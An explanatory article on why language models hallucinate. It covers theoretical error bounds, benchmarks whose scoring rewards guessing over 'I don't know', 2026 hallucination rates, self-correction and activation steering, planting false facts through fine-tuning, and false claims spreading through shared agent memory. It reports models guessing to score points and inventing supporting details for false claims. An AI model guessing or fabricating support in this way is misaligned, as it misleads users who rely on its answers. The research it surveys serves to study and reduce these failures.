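An example shows where the inequality comes from. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 5% of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they are more than 5% of what the model produces. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 25% of real text. If δ is 0.02, at least 23% of what the model produces must be statements it would reject. If there are 364 errors for every valid statement, valid statements account for at most 0.3% of the model's output within that 23%, because there are only |V| of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must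 be errors, so the total error rate is at least 5% + 23% − 0.3% = 27.7%. The formula gives the same result with a misjudgement rate of (5% + 25%)/2 = 15%.

If nobody could judge a kind of statement from the training text, a calibrated model will therefore often get it wrong. Birthdays are the standard example, with one right date and 364 wrong ones. The 2023 formula gives no useful minimum for them, because it subtracts 300/364, or 0.82. Kalai and colleagues give a better one that also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know":

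error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are the only example answering their question, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With N at 100 million, s at 0.20 and δ at 0.02, the minimum error rate is 16%. The researchers also prove that some calibrated method would err only about 20% of the time under these conditions, so the minimum couldn't be raised much.

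"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarises the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is easy to misread, because s is the share of birthday mentions, not of people, that are one-offs. Suppose the training text gives the birthdays of 80 people ten times each and of 20 people once each. A fifth of the people appear once, but s is only 20/820, or 2.4%. The error rate also assumes that questions ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, so it should be far higher for questions only about obscure people and almost zero for questions about Einstein.

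### What the minimum leaves out

These results apply to models that have only learned to predict text. A system that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would predict text very badly, so its δ would be large and the inequality would allow an error rate of zero. Fine-tuning can move a chatbot in the same direction. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, although the title of the 2023 paper seems to suggest it.

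Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that the 2023 framework has no notion of truth beyond the documents. It counts a statement as a fact if the document distribution contains it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that is absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, while "vegetative electron microscopy" would count as a fact if papers containing the phrase were part of the distribution. The theory therefore explains why models invent things, but not why they repeat other people's mistakes or why some models give the same wrong answer every time. A model that was merely spreading its probability over unseen birthdays would name different dates.

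### Why guessing pays

Fine-tuning can teach a model to say "I don't know", but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Over 365 such questions, it gives about 364 false answers and still scores higher than a model that always says "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

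Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of their paper, published in *Nature*. The model o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but scored slightly lower on accuracy.

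The 2025 paper proposes penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t sure, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake). At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, compared with zero for declining. At 60% confidence, it is −0.6. When the questions included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

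The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged that the two disagreed. All four models then gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at the share of questions answered correctly would have rejected the safeguard.

That is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage safeguards, but weaker evidence that they are the main reason models guess. Another possible cause is training on human ratings, and *I-CALM* (2026) cites research showing that this can make models' language more overconfident. Developers also all face the same popular tests, yet their models differ greatly in how often they guess.

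### Error rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, introduced a set of difficult factual questions on more than 40 topics to measure guessing. All but three of the models it evaluated were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The test's *hallucination rate* is based only on the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

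In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% of answers correct. But arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way*, a blog post from June 2026, quotes a hallucination rate of 86% for the same model. Together, these figures imply that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 6%. The post also quotes rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2.

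The lowest rates have since fallen a long way. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports Artificial Analysis's November figure of 4.2% for a Google model that had not yet been released, the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The model gave wrong answers to 4.2% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Those made up at most 55% of the total, so it was wrong on no more than 2.3% of all the questions. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Still, a model evidently can know a great deal and rarely guess, so the theoretical minimum for text predictors doesn't limit finished products very much.

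These questions are hard on purpose, and error rates in everyday use should be lower. But models also make mistakes on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model's score in December 2026 was 92.4%, which means it got about one easy question in thirteen wrong at least once.

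People also rely on chatbots' claims without checking them. Voss cites a public tracker that had recorded 1,598 US court cases involving invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This rise is consistent with the Stanford finding about references, since more lawyers may be using chatbots, and some may be using older ones.

### Taking back a wrong answer

A wrong answer does less harm if the model corrects it straight away. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied how often models do this without being asked. They collected wrong answers that the model's other answers contradicted. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City answers "Hillary Clinton", but when asked separately where she was born, it correctly says Chicago. Yang and Jia then let the model continue writing after each wrong answer.

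| Wrong answers the model took back | People with a given job and birthplace | Children of a given celebrity's parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models rarely took back an answer, but when they did, the answer was wrong in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a truth probe on right and wrong answers from three other sets of questions, then applied it to the activations just after the model's answer. The probe was poor at predicting whether the answer was right, but much better at predicting whether the model would take it back. The activations just after "Hillary Clinton" tended to look like those after a correct answer, even though the model had stored her birthplace.

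The researchers then changed the activations at the last word of the answer. The models took back more than 70% of all their answers when the activations were pushed towards "false", and almost none when they were pushed towards "true". This is stronger evidence than the probe's predictions, because it shows that the signal affects what the model does. But pushing towards "false" doesn't fix the problem, because the models took back right answers as well as wrong ones. Fine-tuning worked better, because it trained the models to take back wrong answers and stand by right ones. It also brought the probe's readings closer to the truth.

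Yang and Jia aptly call the signal a "momentary" belief. The model has produced a name that loosely fits the question but hasn't yet compared it with what it has stored about Clinton. It doesn't firmly believe that she was born in New York, since it contradicts this when asked. The study left out models that reason before answering, which often write things like "Wait, no" and check themselves, so its low percentages don't apply to them.

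### Reasons supplied afterwards

Pushing the models towards "false" worked partly by making them keep writing. They added details after the name, such as a birthplace or profession, which could reveal the mistake. Pushing them towards "true" made them more likely to stop right after the name. The text that follows an answer can therefore serve as a check on it, at least when the model is already uncertain.

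Models can also defend a false claim by inventing details to support it. Sutradhar and Roger's models did this, and models can do it without special training. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, Claude was asked what "PGGB" stands for. It wrongly replied that PGGB was most commonly an investment fund, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The extra detail makes the answer sound researched, but it probably came from the same process that produced the name.

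None of these experiments directly measured how accurately a model explains an ordinary fact it has recalled, so it is unclear how often such explanations are right. An explanation can still be useful if the reader can check it, even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the model. If a model says that Fermat's Last Theorem is true because Wiles proved it, the reader can look up the proof. A reason that can't be checked, such as "this is well established", adds nothing to the original answer.

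### A wrong answer and a right decision

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that a model may not act on the answer it gives, whether that answer is true or false. They trained eight models on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. They then had the models help pick a country's capital from eight cards. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule chose the card that best matched its answers.

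When Tian and Rizoiu tested Llama 3.1 8B directly, it preferred the false capital to the true one 99.4% of the time. In the card game, its answers led to the false capital only 2.8% of the time and to the true one 88.4% of the time. After the same training with true statements instead of false ones, the card-game figures were 1.1% and 95.8%. The model repeated the false claim when tested directly but mostly didn't use it in the game. By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues planted claims with thousands of varied documents, models did use them in related tasks.

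A model's decisions can also remain damaged when it answers direct questions correctly. In a version with 500 statements per fact, the smallest model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one in 63 games. In 26 of these, it still preferred the true capital when asked directly. Training on the true facts afterwards restored the direct answers but not the decisions. The smallest model got only 56.5% of games right even after training on true statements, so its results may partly reflect how fragile its answers were.

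Tian and Rizoiu saw a similar pattern with real posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The models trained on the false posts often did so without repeating the false number, so a fact-checker who asked only about the number could have missed the false story.

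### A false note in a shared memory

Models can also repeat unverified claims they have read in notes, including notes by other models. Developers increasingly let several AI agents share a store of such notes. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six agents read invented source material over six rounds and proposed claims for a shared store. Another copy of the model then answered questions using only the store. The researchers ran the experiment with Claude Opus 5 and three small open models.

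When the store contained one false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the models asserted the claim in 97% to 99% of 553 tests. When the store also contained a true claim that contradicted the false one, they gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and mentioned both answers in another 29%. The false claim therefore appeared in about 44% of answers, ranging from 16% for Claude to 60% for Qwen. When there were three or more false claims and one true one, the models gave only the false answer in 42% of tests.

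The 97% to 99% result is less worrying given the experiment's design. The experimenters made up all the facts, so the models had no other knowledge to check them against, and the models always declined to answer when no claim had been stored. A person with only one source would probably repeat it too. The competing true claim also came later and was presented as an authoritative confirmation, so its authority may have helped as much as the contradiction. But in practice an agent often has only one note to go on, and nothing in the note shows that the claim is wrong.

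Agreement between notes doesn't establish that a claim is reliable, because agents copy one another. An agent that restates a claim in its own words seems to support it but adds no evidence. Li and colleagues tried several rules for deciding which claims to admit. The most successful admitted only claims from sources labelled authoritative, and reduced false answers to between 6% and 9%. When the experimenters labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official register, false answers under this rule rose to 70%. Even a rule that used a complete and accurate record of who had copied whom admitted a false claim 95% of the time if a second source had stated it independently.

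A model's weights have a similar problem, since training also pools many texts that copy one another. Unlike the weights, the shared store records what each agent wrote and read, so somebody can trace a false claim and delete it.

### Reasoning, searching and checking

Reasoning before answering helps most with claims that a model could derive but hasn't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, spells out the word and counts one D. Reasoning also helps models break down claims and can make a stored arbitrary fact easier to retrieve, but it can't confirm that the fact is correct.

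Retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents from the web or a database, has almost the opposite strengths. It is well suited to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can be looked up in a register of births. It can also help with unpacking, because models can reverse a statement in their prompt that they can't reverse from memory. It helps much less with derivation, unless someone has already published the result.

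The limits of retrieval are partly practical. A model has to identify when a search is needed, choose a suitable query, and detect when the results don't contain the answer. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search fails, ordinary grading still rewards a guess. 張 (2026), in *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎*, reports that retrieval can reduce hallucinations by 30% to 70%. The article also cites a February 2026 study that found an average hallucination rate of 30.2% for the best model even with web search, but it doesn't name the study or describe its questions, so the figure is hard to compare with others. The shared-memory experiment also shows that false information can be as convincing as true information when a model retrieves it.

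Checking with tools gives the strongest assurance, but for the narrowest range of claims. A calculator can confirm a sum, a test can show that a program works on particular inputs, and Lean can confirm a proof. Someone relying on a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't need to trust the model that helped write it, but would need to trust that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Lean can't check that, and it can't confirm an arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday.

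### Training models to claim less

Developers can also train a model to decline when it is unsure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewards models for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems, so abstention can help with claims that a model can't derive as well as with arbitrary facts. It doesn't help when a model can recite a claim but not explain it, because the model can still answer when someone asks for the claim itself.

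Abstention also depends on the model having some sign that it might be wrong, so abstention tends to miss errors that the model repeats every time or that look like correct recall.

A different approach uses the model's own signals of truth to choose its training data. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), models wrote texts such as biographies, and a program split these into single claims. A truth probe removed the claims it classified as false, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the rest. The table gives the results for biographies by Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights.

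| Fine-tuned on | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Text from Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Its own text, with claims removed at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Its own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Its own text, checked by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Surprisingly, the probe was a better filter than Wikipedia. This may be because training on true but unfamiliar facts teaches a model to assert things it hasn't learned, which the probe avoids by keeping claims the model has already learned.

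But half of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Even removing claims at random raised the share of correct claims from 29.6% to 53.4%, and made the answers much shorter. The original model's answers each contained roughly 19 correct claims and 44 wrong ones, compared with about 8 correct and 2 or 3 wrong after the probe-based training. Whether the shorter answers are better depends on what the reader needs. The method also can't remove a falsehood that the model has stored as true, because the probe relies on the same memory. It therefore helps mainly with arbitrary facts that the model has only partly memorised.

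The most radical remedy is to prevent a model from memorising such facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the names in the training text with labels such as PERSON184 and trained small models on the result. When a question is asked, a program replaces the names in the question and any document supplied with it in the same way, then restores them in the answer. Without a document, these models could answer almost no factual questions.

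When given documents, the models without names did better than otherwise identical models trained on ordinary text. With passages from Wikipedia, their accuracy on one set of trivia questions was 63.4%, compared with 52.8% for the ordinary models, and they declined to answer 17% of the questions, compared with 10%. On a fact-checking test, they also scored higher when the search had missed the relevant passage, with 62.7 against 54.3.

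The largest of these models had only 3 billion weights, so it isn't clear that a large model would have the same advantage. Another serious drawback is that such a model has to look up even the capital of France. The method helps with arbitrary facts about named people, places and organisations, if a reliable document exists. It doesn't teach a model to derive anything, and it doesn't affect memorised claims that contain no names, so it probably wouldn't prevent errors like "vegetative electron microscopy".
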